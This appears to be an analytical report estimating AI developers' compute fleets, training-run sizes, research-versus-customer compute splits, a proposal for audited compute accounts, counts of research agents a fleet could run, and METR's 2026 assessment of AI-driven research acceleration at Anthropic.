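The 40% applies to the chips' peak 8-bit speed. If Anthropic trains with 16-bit numbers and reaches 40% of the lower 16-bit peak, all the times double. Even then, the whole fleet would need only two and a half days.

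A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 35 million H100e-hours at 40% utilization, which costs about $70 million at $2 an hour. That is less than 1% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

An earlier statement from Anthropic fits this calculation. The company told a writer, quoted by Willison (2025) in March 2025, that Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. At $2 an hour and 40% utilization, $30 million would pay for about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthropic also said that future models would be much bigger. If training Sonnet 3.7 took about that much compute, most of the models released in 2026 could have taken at most two to three times as much.

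Outsiders might overestimate a training run by assuming that a developer trains its new model on half its fleet for three months. For Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025, that would give 3.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Going by Kaplan's statement, this is at least 37 times too high for most of the models Anthropic released in 2026.

OpenAI's training runs haven't always grown as it added chips. Epoch AI estimated that the final training run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 came out about six months later and OpenAI was adding chips quickly. Epoch AI thought OpenAI was under market pressure and didn't want to take the time for a larger run. Once experiments are included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5.

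A developer also doesn't need a large fleet for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. backslashN considers this very bad for international agreements that would control AI by monitoring large clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters could be enough to train dangerous models. The table supports part of that argument, since 11,000 H100e, enough for such a run, is less than 1% of Anthropic's fleet. But a developer with so few chips could do only about three such runs a year, with nothing left for experiments. At OpenAI in 2024, final runs took only a tenth of research compute, so a developer that had to find everything out for itself would need far more chips than the final run requires. Epoch AI has pointed out that it would need fewer if it could copy what others had already learned.

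### How fast the split can change

Most AI chips can serve customers one day and run experiments the next. Switching them requires new software and perhaps some rearrangement of the network, but no construction. A developer can therefore change how much compute it uses for research much faster than it can change its total number of chips.

If Anthropic moved 15% of its end-2025 fleet from customers to research, it would have another 180,000 H100e for research, slightly more than the 171,000 that came into use at New Carlisle on December 23, 2025. Outsiders could follow the construction at New Carlisle for months, but satellite images wouldn't show the change of use, because the buildings and cooling equipment would be the same and the chips would still be running. The change wouldn't appear in chip sales either, and Anthropic's cloud bill would stay the same because a rented chip usually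 costs the same whatever it runs.

The only well-documented change in the share of compute used for research occurred between 2024 and 2025, when OpenAI's spending on research compute rose 1.8-fold and its spending on other compute rose fourfold, from $1.8 billion to $7.3 billion. Applying the 2024 research share to OpenAI's 2025 fleet would give 1.28 million H100e for research, a third too many. The spending figures are annual totals, so they don't show whether the share changed gradually or fluctuated from month to month.

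Developers have reasons to move compute in both directions. When customer demand rises suddenly, each chip moved out of research can bring in revenue. But Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment* quotes Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, as saying that the company won't go below a certain level of compute for model development, even if this makes it harder to serve customers. He apparently didn't give a number for that level.

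AI systems that make researchers more productive create the opposite pressure. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that if researchers can think up and program more experiments, they need more chips to run them, so the developer has a strong incentive to increase its research compute.

Some compute is harder to switch to other uses, such as the chips that cloud companies use to serve a developer's models. Large training runs also need many chips in one place, with fast connections between them, so chips freed from serving customers in a dozen data centers would be more useful for small experiments or for running AI agents than for a single large run.

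These uncertainties also limit forecasts. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If 55% goes to research, as in 2025, that will be $27.5 billion, and if the share falls to 40%, it will be $20 billion. Both are more than twice the $9 billion of 2025, so OpenAI's research compute has very likely grown a lot, but the size of the increase depends heavily on the research share, which outsiders can't observe.

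### Audited compute accounts

Developers could resolve much of this uncertainty by regularly publishing how they use their compute. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic has called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations monitor its measurements and to give them about as much access to its systems and data as its own risk assessment teams have.

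In November 2026 Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published a detailed proposal for such accounts. Their aim is to make it possible to check whether a company that promises to slow down is really doing so. The procedure has four steps:

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips. For research jobs, the log lists the owner, the type of chip, the time, the code and data, and any other jobs or agents that the job started. For inference, it lists the account, the model and the amount of text processed.
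2. The company converts all chip-hours to a common unit such as H100e. People and AI systems then sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't, and the company estimates how much compute stood idle.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its conversion ratios and an estimate of the error. It also describes about 30 projects from the non-capabilities group, which it picks at random in proportion to their compute.
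4. An independent auditor checks the published account.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with two invented accounts, one for normal operation and one for a company that has moved most of its research compute to other uses:

| Use | Normal | Slowed down |
|---|---|---|
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that also feeds training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
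| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In the normal account, "other research" is about 6% of all research compute, the same as the safety share Anthropic reported for July. The definitions are also similar, since both exclude work that improves both safety and capabilities. The two columns could describe the same chips in the same buildings, even though the second shows less than a third as much capabilities research as the first.

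Dean and Larsen estimate that limiting capabilities work to 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (very rapid progress driven by AI systems doing AI research) by about a year. They published quickly and say they aren't very confident in any particular detail of the proposal.

Dean and Larsen also argue that the basic procedure isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under a limit has much more reason to cheat than one that only publishes statistics. They think extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to get around the rules.

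An error of that size would still matter. If the error is 6% of all compute, a company that reports using 15% for capabilities research could be using 21%, which is 40% more than it reports. For a fleet like OpenAI's at the end of 2025, 6% is about 104,000 H100 equivalents. At 40% utilization, that much hardware could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in two weeks.

Two loopholes worry Dean and Larsen most, partly because companies could use them without openly lying. One is external compute, meaning work that runs on chips outside the account. Independent fleet estimates could expose this only if the hidden fleet were very large. The 90% interval for OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 is more than 900,000 H100e wide, so an extra 100,000 would go unnoticed. An auditor with access to the company's cloud contracts and invoices could probably detect much smaller amounts, unless a partner or subsidiary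 paid for the chips.

The other loophole is to classify capabilities research as something else. The random sample of 30 projects should help against this. If 10% of the compute in the non-capabilities group really went to capabilities research, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one such project. At 2%, the chance would be 45%. The auditor would also have to recognize the project from its description, which may be harder than finding it.

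Recognizing capabilities research requires a clear definition, and many projects are borderline. A better method for finding errors in a model's reasoning, for example, could make the model both safer and more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, write that the simplest rule would be to count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. They prefer a narrower definition so that a company under a limit can still use its chips for safety research and customers. They would count doubtful cases as capabilities research, because wrongly limiting a harmless project does less damage than letting a company speed up its capabilities research by calling it something else. They would also mostly ignore projects that use little compute.

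Dean and Larsen acknowledge that executives could lie and that employees could hide projects from their managers. They recommend that companies put the accounts in documents where false statements have legal consequences. Companies would start with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish, and could later add the accounts to their financial reports. Even without a perfect audit, this would give a company's board and chief executive a strong reason to check the numbers themselves.

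## How many AI research agents a developer could run at once

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a search engine. Developers increasingly use agents for research. The number of agents that a given amount of compute could run can vary by a factor of thirty, depending on the model, the chips and the length of the agents' conversations.

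### The simple formula

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. If we know how fast the chips can write tokens and how fast each agent needs them, the number of agents is:

agents = H100e assigned to agents × tokens per second per H100e ÷ tokens per second per agent

The middle term depends on the size of the model. A model's parameters are the numbers it learned during training. To produce a token, the chip multiplies each parameter by another number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters count. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, has about 1.6 trillion parameters but only 49 billion active ones, according to Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*. The speed of one H100e is therefore:

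tokens per second = 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × utilization ÷ (2 × active parameters)

Suppose Anthropic assigned a tenth of its estimated fleet at the end of 2025, or 119,000 H100e, to running agents. If the model has 100 billion active parameters and the chips reach 20% of their peak speed, each H100e generates about 2,000 tokens per second. If each agent generates 50 tokens per second, those chips could run 4.7 million agents at once.

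None of these inputs is well known. The one-tenth share is only an illustration, although on one reading of Anthropic's figures for July 2026, AI-driven work took about an eighth of its research compute. The leading American developers rarely publish the size of their models. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 had 50 billion to 300 billion active parameters and that chips running such models reach 5% to 30% of their peak. The formula gives 390,000 agents with the least favorable of those values and 14 million with the most favorable.

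### Reading, memory and idle time

The formula counts only the tokens an agent writes, but agents read far more than they write. SemiAnalysis recorded its own staff's work with coding agents and built a benchmark, AgentX, that replays 393 of the sessions on different chips. The median request in these sessions contained 142,000 tokens of input and produced 444 tokens of output.

Most of that input is the conversation so far, which the system has already processed and can reuse. vLLM (2026), the team behind a widely used program for running models, puts the reusable share at more than 96%. The remaining 4% is still about 5,700 new input tokens for every 444 tokens the model writes.

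Reading a token takes the same two operations per active parameter as writing one, but it uses the chip more efficiently because the model can process all the new input at once. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compared a theoretical model with 111 real test runs and found that chips reach about 65% of their peak in this kind of work. If reading runs at 65% and writing at 20%, an agent needs about five times as much compute as the simple formula gives, which reduces the estimate from 4.7 million agents to just under 1 million. Even that estimate is optimistic, because the calculation ignores the extra operations that relate each new token to everything earlier in the conversation.

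Writing is slow because the chip has to fetch all the active parameters from memory for each token. At 8 bits each, 100 billion parameters take up 100 gigabytes. An H100 can move 3.35 terabytes per second, so if it served one conversation at a time, it would write only 33 tokens per second instead of 2,000. Developers get around this by serving many conversations together, so that each fetch produces one token for each conversation.

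Conversations can share one copy of a model, but each needs its own KV cache, the record that the system keeps of that conversation. Epoch AI's example is Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with 1 trillion parameters that occupy 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each. A conversation of 8,000 tokens adds 0.28 gigabytes, and one of 128,000 tokens adds about 4.5 gigabytes. A thousand of the longer conversations therefore take up about nine times as much memory as the model.

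A rack of 72 GB200s would have to move all of this, about 5 terabytes, to write the next token in each of the thousand conversations. The rack's peak rate is 576 terabytes per second, but Epoch AI found that real systems reach only about 30% of that. At that rate, writing one token in every conversation would take 29 milliseconds, so each agent would write about 35 tokens per second. Speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, can roughly triple that speed.

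The conversations also have to fit in memory. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* reports that a system with eight B300s held about 43 million tokens of conversation in fast memory while running 384 sessions. The same setup with eight B200s held 22 million tokens while running 196 sessions. Both work out to about 112,000 tokens per session. The B300 has 50% more memory than the B200 but about twice as much room for conversations, because the model takes up the same space on both. At 4 bits per parameter, DeepSeek V4 Pro needs about 800 gigabytes, more than half the memory of eight B200s.

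When fast memory is full, the system can move conversations to the server's ordinary memory and fetch them later. This lets it run more agents but slows them down. SemiAnalysis found that on the older H200, the delays became unreasonable as the number of users grew.

Idle time increases the number of agents a developer can run, because the chips can work for other agents while one waits for a program to run or a file to open. The median wait in the AgentX sessions was 3.84 seconds, while writing 444 tokens at 50 tokens per second takes about 9 seconds. An agent with these typical values would write about 70% of the time, so the same chips could serve 1.4 times as many agents if they had enough memory.

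Real agents probably spend less of their time writing than that. In vLLM's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, each session processed about 3,900 tokens per second, most of them reused input. At the median request size, that is one request every 37 seconds, with about 8 of those seconds spent writing. A few very long outputs would raise the average, but an agent described as running at 50 tokens per second may well average fewer than 25 tokens per second over a whole day.

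### Agent capacity in real tests

Benchmarks such as AgentX include all these effects, so they give a better estimate than the formula. vLLM reports how many sessions three Chinese models could sustain while nearly all users received at least 50 tokens per second. The last column below applies the results to 119,000 H100e, counting each GB300 or B300 as 2.53 H100e:

| Model | Parameters | Test result | Agents per chip | Agents on 119,000 H100e |
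|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 256 on 12 GB300s | 21 | 1.0 million |
| MiniMax M3 | 428 billion | 24 on 2 B300s | 12 | 560,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 48 on 16 GB300s | 3 | 140,000 |

For DeepSeek V4 Pro, with its 49 billion active parameters, the simple formula would give 9.6 million agents, almost ten times the measured result.

Kimi K3 is probably the best guide to the largest American models. Quilici and colleagues use it as a stand-in for Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Fable 5, which they put in the same range of total parameters. Anthropic might get better results than vLLM did, since it can tune its software for its own models. Still, 140,000 is a more realistic starting point than 4.7 million for estimating how many agents a developer could run at once on its best model.

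A model's size alone is a poor predictor of how many agents each chip can support. MiniMax M3 is much smaller than DeepSeek V4 Pro but supported fewer agents per chip, partly because vLLM ran it on only two chips and at a higher speed, 74 tokens per second instead of 58. A model's design also matters, especially how much memory the model needs for each token of conversation.

The type of chip can matter even more, and converting to H100e doesn't account for much of the difference. NVIDIA reports that in Artificial Analysis' test with coding agents, a GB300 served 57.5 agents at 30 tokens per second and an H200 only 1.4. Per H100e, the GB300 served 16 times as many agents. 119,000 H100e of GB300s would run 2.7 million of these agents, while 119,000 H100e of H200s would run only 167,000. The sessions in this test have an average input of about 27,000 tokens and are easier to serve than those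 in AgentX.

The comparison may somewhat understate the H200's performance. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) explains that NVIDIA tuned the GB300 system, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 without NVIDIA's help. Even so, the gap is too large to ignore when estimating how many agents an older fleet could run. Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 consisted largely of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which neither benchmark covered in its first results, so the GB300 figures are probably too high for that fleet.

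### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time. It starts from DeepSeek V4 Pro on a tenth of Anthropic's fleet and assumes that all the chips are as good as GB300s:

| Change | Agents |
|---|---|
| None: DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50 tokens per second, 10% of the fleet | 1.0 million |
| 5% of the fleet | 500,000 |
| 20% of the fleet | 2.0 million |
| 30 tokens per second | 1.2–2.0 million |
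| 100 tokens per second | 60,000–120,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 140,000 |

The number of agents is proportional to the share of the fleet. Model choice and speed have much larger effects over the ranges shown. In the simple formula, doubling the speed halves the number of agents, but on real systems it can cut the number by a factor of about nine to seventeen.

The speed results come from SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300*. A B300 processed about 72,000 tokens per second, including reused input, when each user received 50 tokens per second, but only 8,300 when each user received 100. The table gives ranges because a faster agent may process up to twice as many tokens, or hardly any more if it spends most of its time waiting for tools.

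Part of the drop at higher speeds may disappear as engineers improve the software for those speeds, and newer chips should also help. NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin systems process up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300 at 160 tokens per second per user. Current chips do badly at that speed, so the gain at 50 tokens per second is probably much smaller.

Developers can choose between running many slow agents and a few fast ones. Many slow agents suit work that can be split into independent parts, such as testing hundreds of small changes to a program. When each step depends on the last, a few fast agents may finish sooner.

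### Leaving compute for experiments

AI research needs compute for experiments as well as for the agents that plan them. A better estimate of the number of research agents is therefore:

research agents = research compute ÷ (compute to run one agent + experiment compute per agent)

In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) projected that a leading developer might use 6% of its compute to run research agents and 35% for experiments in late 2027. Dean didn't expect the share for agents to go higher, because the developer would have plenty of research labor but too little compute for its experiments.

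Suppose Anthropic used 45% of its end-2025 fleet for agents and their experiments together, or about 536,000 H100e. By vLLM's measurements, running one agent takes about 0.12 H100e with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.84 with Kimi K3. The number of agents then depends on how much experiment compute each one gets:

| Experiment compute per agent | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 million | 635,000 |
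| 1 H100e | 479,000 | 291,000 |
| 8 H100e | 66,000 | 61,000 |

If agents use no compute for experiments, the choice of model changes the number a developer could run at once by a factor of seven. If each agent gets 8 H100e for experiments, the choice hardly matters, because experiments take more than 90% of the compute. The AI 2027 projection implies a similar amount per agent, about 3 H100e in early 2027 and 9 by the end of the year.

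Eight H100e per agent is still a small amount of compute. A test that needs 64 H100e for a day would use eight days of an agent's allowance. Some research agents need much less because they write code, check data or read results without training anything. A developer would probably give most of its experiment compute to a minority of agents and have the rest support them.

### Published estimates

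Dean's forecast is the best-known count of research agents. It projects that the leading developer will run 300,000 copies of its model at 230 tokens per second in early 2027, and 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second by the end of that year. The forecast's summary gives higher figures of about a million copies at 500 words per second.

Dean worked mainly from memory bandwidth and assumed that the developer would have its own chips designed for running models. In one example, a thousand of these chips could run either 440,000 copies of a model at 45 tokens per second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 each. The faster copies would together produce only about a fifteenth as many tokens.

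The early-2027 figure looks too high for the model Dean had in mind. The 300,000 copies would run on 400,000 H100e, so each H100e would have to process about 170 tokens per second. Dean expected a model of roughly 10 trillion active parameters, which would take 2 × 10¹³ operations per token. Each H100e would therefore have to do 3.45 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, 1.7 times its 8-bit peak. With 4-bit numbers, that rate would be 87% of its peak, still well above the 65% that Epoch AI found for reading and far above normal rates for writing.

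The number of copies may still not be too high, because a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 1/200 as many active parameters as Dean expected. By vLLM's measurements, GB300s equivalent to 400,000 H100s would run 3.4 million agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro or 470,000 with Kimi K3, but at only 50 to 60 tokens per second instead of 230.

Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate covers "digital workers" doing all kinds of tasks. Epoch AI started from the roughly 480,000 H100e that OpenAI was using to run models. It combined the compute formula with a separate estimate from ChatGPT's message counts, which gave a median of 19 trillion tokens per day. It converted these into about 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. The interval is wide mostly because of uncertainty about how many tokens equal a day of human work.

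Epoch AI's 2026 study estimated that the world's 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s, equivalent to about 8.6 million H100s, could generate 20 billion tokens per second if they all ran Kimi K2.6 and each request had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. With 128,000 tokens of input, they could generate only 500 million per second.

The table puts the estimates on a common scale:

| Estimate | H100e for running AI | Tokens per second per H100e |
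|---|---|---|
| Simple formula, 100 billion active parameters | 119,000 | 2,000 |
| Dean, early 2027 | 400,000 | 170 |
| Dean, late 2027 | 1 million | 260 |
| Epoch AI, OpenAI in 2025 | 480,000 | 460 |
| Epoch AI, short requests | 8.6 million | 2,300 |
| Epoch AI, long requests | 8.6 million | 60 |

At 60 tokens per second per H100e, a tenth of Anthropic's fleet could run about 140,000 agents that each generate 50 tokens per second without pause. This matches the Kimi K3 result by coincidence. Epoch AI used a smaller model and treated every request as new, so the chips had to process all 128,000 input tokens each time. Real agents reuse most of their input, so the estimate is probably too low for a model of that size.

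Epoch AI also estimates that the world's capacity to run a fixed model is growing 3.4-fold a year. If a developer kept the same share of this capacity and used the same model, it could run 3.4 times as many agents a year later. But developers often replace their models with larger ones, which uses up some of the gain.

### Agents and human researchers

Converting a number of agents into an equivalent number of people requires an estimate of how many tokens match a day of human work, and Epoch AI made two. The first assumes that people think at about 380 words per minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The second uses software tasks from the evaluation organization METR. GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million tokens per eight-hour day.

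An agent that writes half the time at 50 tokens per second produces about 2.2 million tokens in 24 hours. It does the work of 0.3 to 2.7 people if judged by METR's tasks, or nine people if judged by thinking speed. So even if we knew the agents' number and speed exactly, a million of them could be equivalent to anywhere from 270,000 to 9 million people.

These rates apply only to tasks that the agents can do. Epoch AI stresses that OpenAI couldn't do the jobs of 7 million employees, because people can do many things that AI systems can't, however much compute the systems use. If agents can write and test code but often choose the wrong experiment, adding more agents produces more code and tests but doesn't improve the choice of experiments. People must then check the results, and their time limits how many agents are useful.

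Copies of one model also differ less from each other than human researchers do. They have the same training and are likely to share blind spots, so a hundred copies working on a problem may try many of the same ideas. But a developer can start thousands of copies within minutes, run them day and night, and upgrade them all as soon as it has an improvement.

It is unclear what should count as one agent. The AgentX benchmark counts a main agent and any subagents it starts for parts of the task as one session. In AgentX, 44% of sessions used at least one subagent, and half of those used four or more. One human researcher may also supervise several sessions, so the number of sessions doesn't show how many separate projects are under way.

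The number of possible agents is still large compared with the present workforce. In 2025 Epoch AI put the total staff of the frontier developers at around 10,000, not all of them researchers. The 61,000 Kimi K3 agents with 8 H100e each for experiments would do the work of 16,000 to 550,000 people on tasks they can do. How much they would speed up research depends on the returns to extra research labor and on how much of the work agents can take over.

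Developers may also run far fewer agents than their chips allow, but use is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. OpenAI's stock of chips can't grow nearly that fast, so if the trend continued, agents would soon have to take compute from experiments, training or customers.

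## What compute reveals about the pace of research

Two developers with equal research compute can progress at very different speeds if one has faster coders or a better sense of which experiments to run. An outsider therefore needs some way to connect compute with labor to judge the pace of research from a chip count. Much of the 2026 debate about this relied on one simple formula and a rare look at Anthropic's internal data.

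### Labor and compute in one formula

The formula comes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. In the version that Tadepalli uses, it is:

pace of software progress = constant × labor^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Software progress means getting more capability from the same training compute, through better algorithms, data or training methods. Labor includes work by people and AI systems.

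If a developer quadruples its research compute but not its labor, the pace of research rises by a factor of 4^0.45, or about 1.9. Quadrupling only labor raises it by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1. Because the exponents add up to 1, quadrupling both makes progress four times as fast. To double the pace by changing only one input, the developer needs 3.5 times the labor or 4.7 times the compute.

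Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold labor speedup as AI assistance that is as useful as having every technical employee work four times as fast without AI. Hiring four times as many people would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate and many steps have to happen in order.

Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year, according to You, but it would be wrong to apply the formula to that growth and conclude that the company's research gets 1.9 times faster every year. Researchers find the easy improvements first, and each new one takes more work. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that growth in staff and compute used to make up for this and kept the pace roughly steady. Research therefore speeds up only when labor or compute grows faster than usual.

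AI agents complicate this further because they run on the same kind of chips as the experiments. With four times the compute, a developer that got all its labor from agents could run four times as many agents and experiments, so progress would be four times as fast. As AI does more of the work, the speedup from quadrupling compute should rise from 1.9 times toward 4 times.

### METR's look inside Anthropic

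From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR and that METR took no payment. METR received free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. It saw scores for unreleased models but didn't have unrestricted access to the models.

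METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the estimate may not apply to messier work.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny gives these estimates of how fast scores have risen since October 2025, compared with before:

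| Analysis | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1–2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR says the lower figure of 1.4 may be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

Unreleased models also affect the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see one large jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the pace. One unusually large training run could cause such a jump, after which progress would return to its old rate. Newer internal models make this explanation less likely, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams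 Building AI*, reports that METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was still able to publish its main conclusions and say which depended on redacted material. It also warns that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so readers with full access might still disagree.

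According to Cotra, under Anthropic's safety policy the company will treat progress as "dramatically accelerated" once it is twice as fast as the best sustained pace from before AI contributed much, provided that AI, rather than faster growth in compute, is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold.

In a public document in August, Anthropic put the speedup from AI at less than two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher value plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July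 models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more, because capabilities depend on training compute as well as software. If software used to account for half of the growth in capabilities and training compute keeps growing as before, software progress must become three times as fast to double the overall pace. If software accounted for two-thirds, software progress must become 2.5 times as fast.

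Greenblatt's formula implies that labor must be five to seven times as productive if research compute stays on its usual path. Cotra gives labor and compute equal weight, allows for a smaller software speedup, and gets four to nine times. Because ideas become harder to find as progress speeds up, Cotra thinks the current figure may be about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speedup at around twelve times.

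Self-reports like these are weak evidence, since people can easily misjudge how long their work would have taken without AI. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, instead estimated productivity from the amount of code. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming the code was as good and concise as before, Kwa concludes that coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's modeling assumptions and conclusion.

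### How much of the credit belongs to compute

Tadepalli accepts that Anthropic has sped up but argues that AI deserves less than half of the credit. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but a developer also uses compute to test ideas. Tadepalli therefore assumes that if AI makes researchers *K* times as productive, the company gives them *K* times as much research compute. The speedup is then:

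*K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45 = *K*

AI contributes 55% of this combined effect and compute 45%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, applies this split to METR's 80% and attributes 44% to AI, 36% to compute and the remaining 20% to other causes.

Faster growth in research compute also reduces the productivity gain needed to explain the acceleration. Suppose software progress doubled and AI and research compute together caused 80% of that, a speedup of about 1.74 times. AI would have had to make researchers 2.7 times as productive if compute stayed on its usual path, but only 1.7 times as productive if compute rose in step with productivity.

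Some of METR's interviews support Tadepalli's view. One researcher said they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", no longer on code. Another said people can try ten ideas and see which ones work. That would be hard to do without running more experiments.

The weakest assumption is that Anthropic can get more compute at a constant price. If its budget is fixed, the same formula implies that Anthropic should keep dividing it between staff and compute in the same proportions, however productive the staff become, so research compute wouldn't rise. Tadepalli considered rising prices and found that AI would get 80% of the combined effect only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of research compute.

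Anthropic's recent contracts suggest that a rise this steep is possible. Anthropic probably paid an average of around $1 per H100e-hour at the end of 2025 and about $4.50 in its short-term deal with SpaceX in 2026, while its fleet grew by a factor of at most 2.3. This comparison exaggerates how fast the cost rises, because the low price is an average for long contracts and the high one is for capacity at short notice. Moving chips from customers to research may also have been cheaper than renting more. Even so, a constant price looks unrealistic for 2026, so AI probably deserves somewhat more credit than Tadepalli's 44%.

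Anthropic may also have been slow to increase its research compute. For AI to account for 80% of the combined effect, Anthropic would have to have made less than a third of the adjustment that is optimal in Tadepalli's model, even after a year. Tadepalli finds this implausible because developers constantly reconsider how they use their chips. Outside estimates don't settle whether Anthropic was slow. Its whole fleet grew almost sixfold in 2025 and probably more slowly in 2026, so research compute could have grown faster in 2026 than in 2025 only if research got a larger share of the fleet. But many of the chips added in 2025 arrived late in the year, just as the acceleration began.

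METR's figure would also be about right if labor mattered far more than compute, with weights of perhaps 0.9 and 0.1. But companies that spend efficiently should pay for each input roughly in proportion to what it contributes, and Epoch AI estimates that research compute costs more than staff. At MiniMax, for example, staff made up only about a quarter of the combined cost. These estimates suggest a weight for labor below 0.55, which would strengthen Tadepalli's case.

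METR and Tadepalli may partly be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought more research compute only because AI had made the extra compute useful, AI indirectly caused the whole speedup, and 80% is a reasonable figure. But a legal limit on research compute would still have prevented the part of the speedup that depended on the extra chips. Tadepalli's way of dividing the credit is more useful for judging whether such a limit would slow AI development.

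### Whether labor can replace experiments

Greenblatt's formula assumes that labor can always substitute for compute, though at a worsening rate. Under this assumption, enough brilliant researchers could make progress a hundred times as fast on the same chips. This seems doubtful, because even a perfect researcher sometimes has to train a model to find out whether an idea works. In *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, O'Shei (2026) makes this objection to extrapolating from METR's result. Faster coding can cut the time to prepare an experiment from days to hours, but the experiment still needs time on a cluster.

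Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. Greenblatt's formula has an elasticity of 1. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the same starting weights, the formula becomes:

pace = 1 ÷ (0.55 ÷ labor + 0.45 ÷ compute)

Here all three quantities are multiples of their starting values. However much labor there is, the pace can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.45, or 2.2 times the original, unless compute rises too. The choice of elasticity makes little difference for modest changes but an enormous one for large changes:

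| Labor, with compute fixed | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.8 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 times | 12.6 | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 24 | 2.2 |

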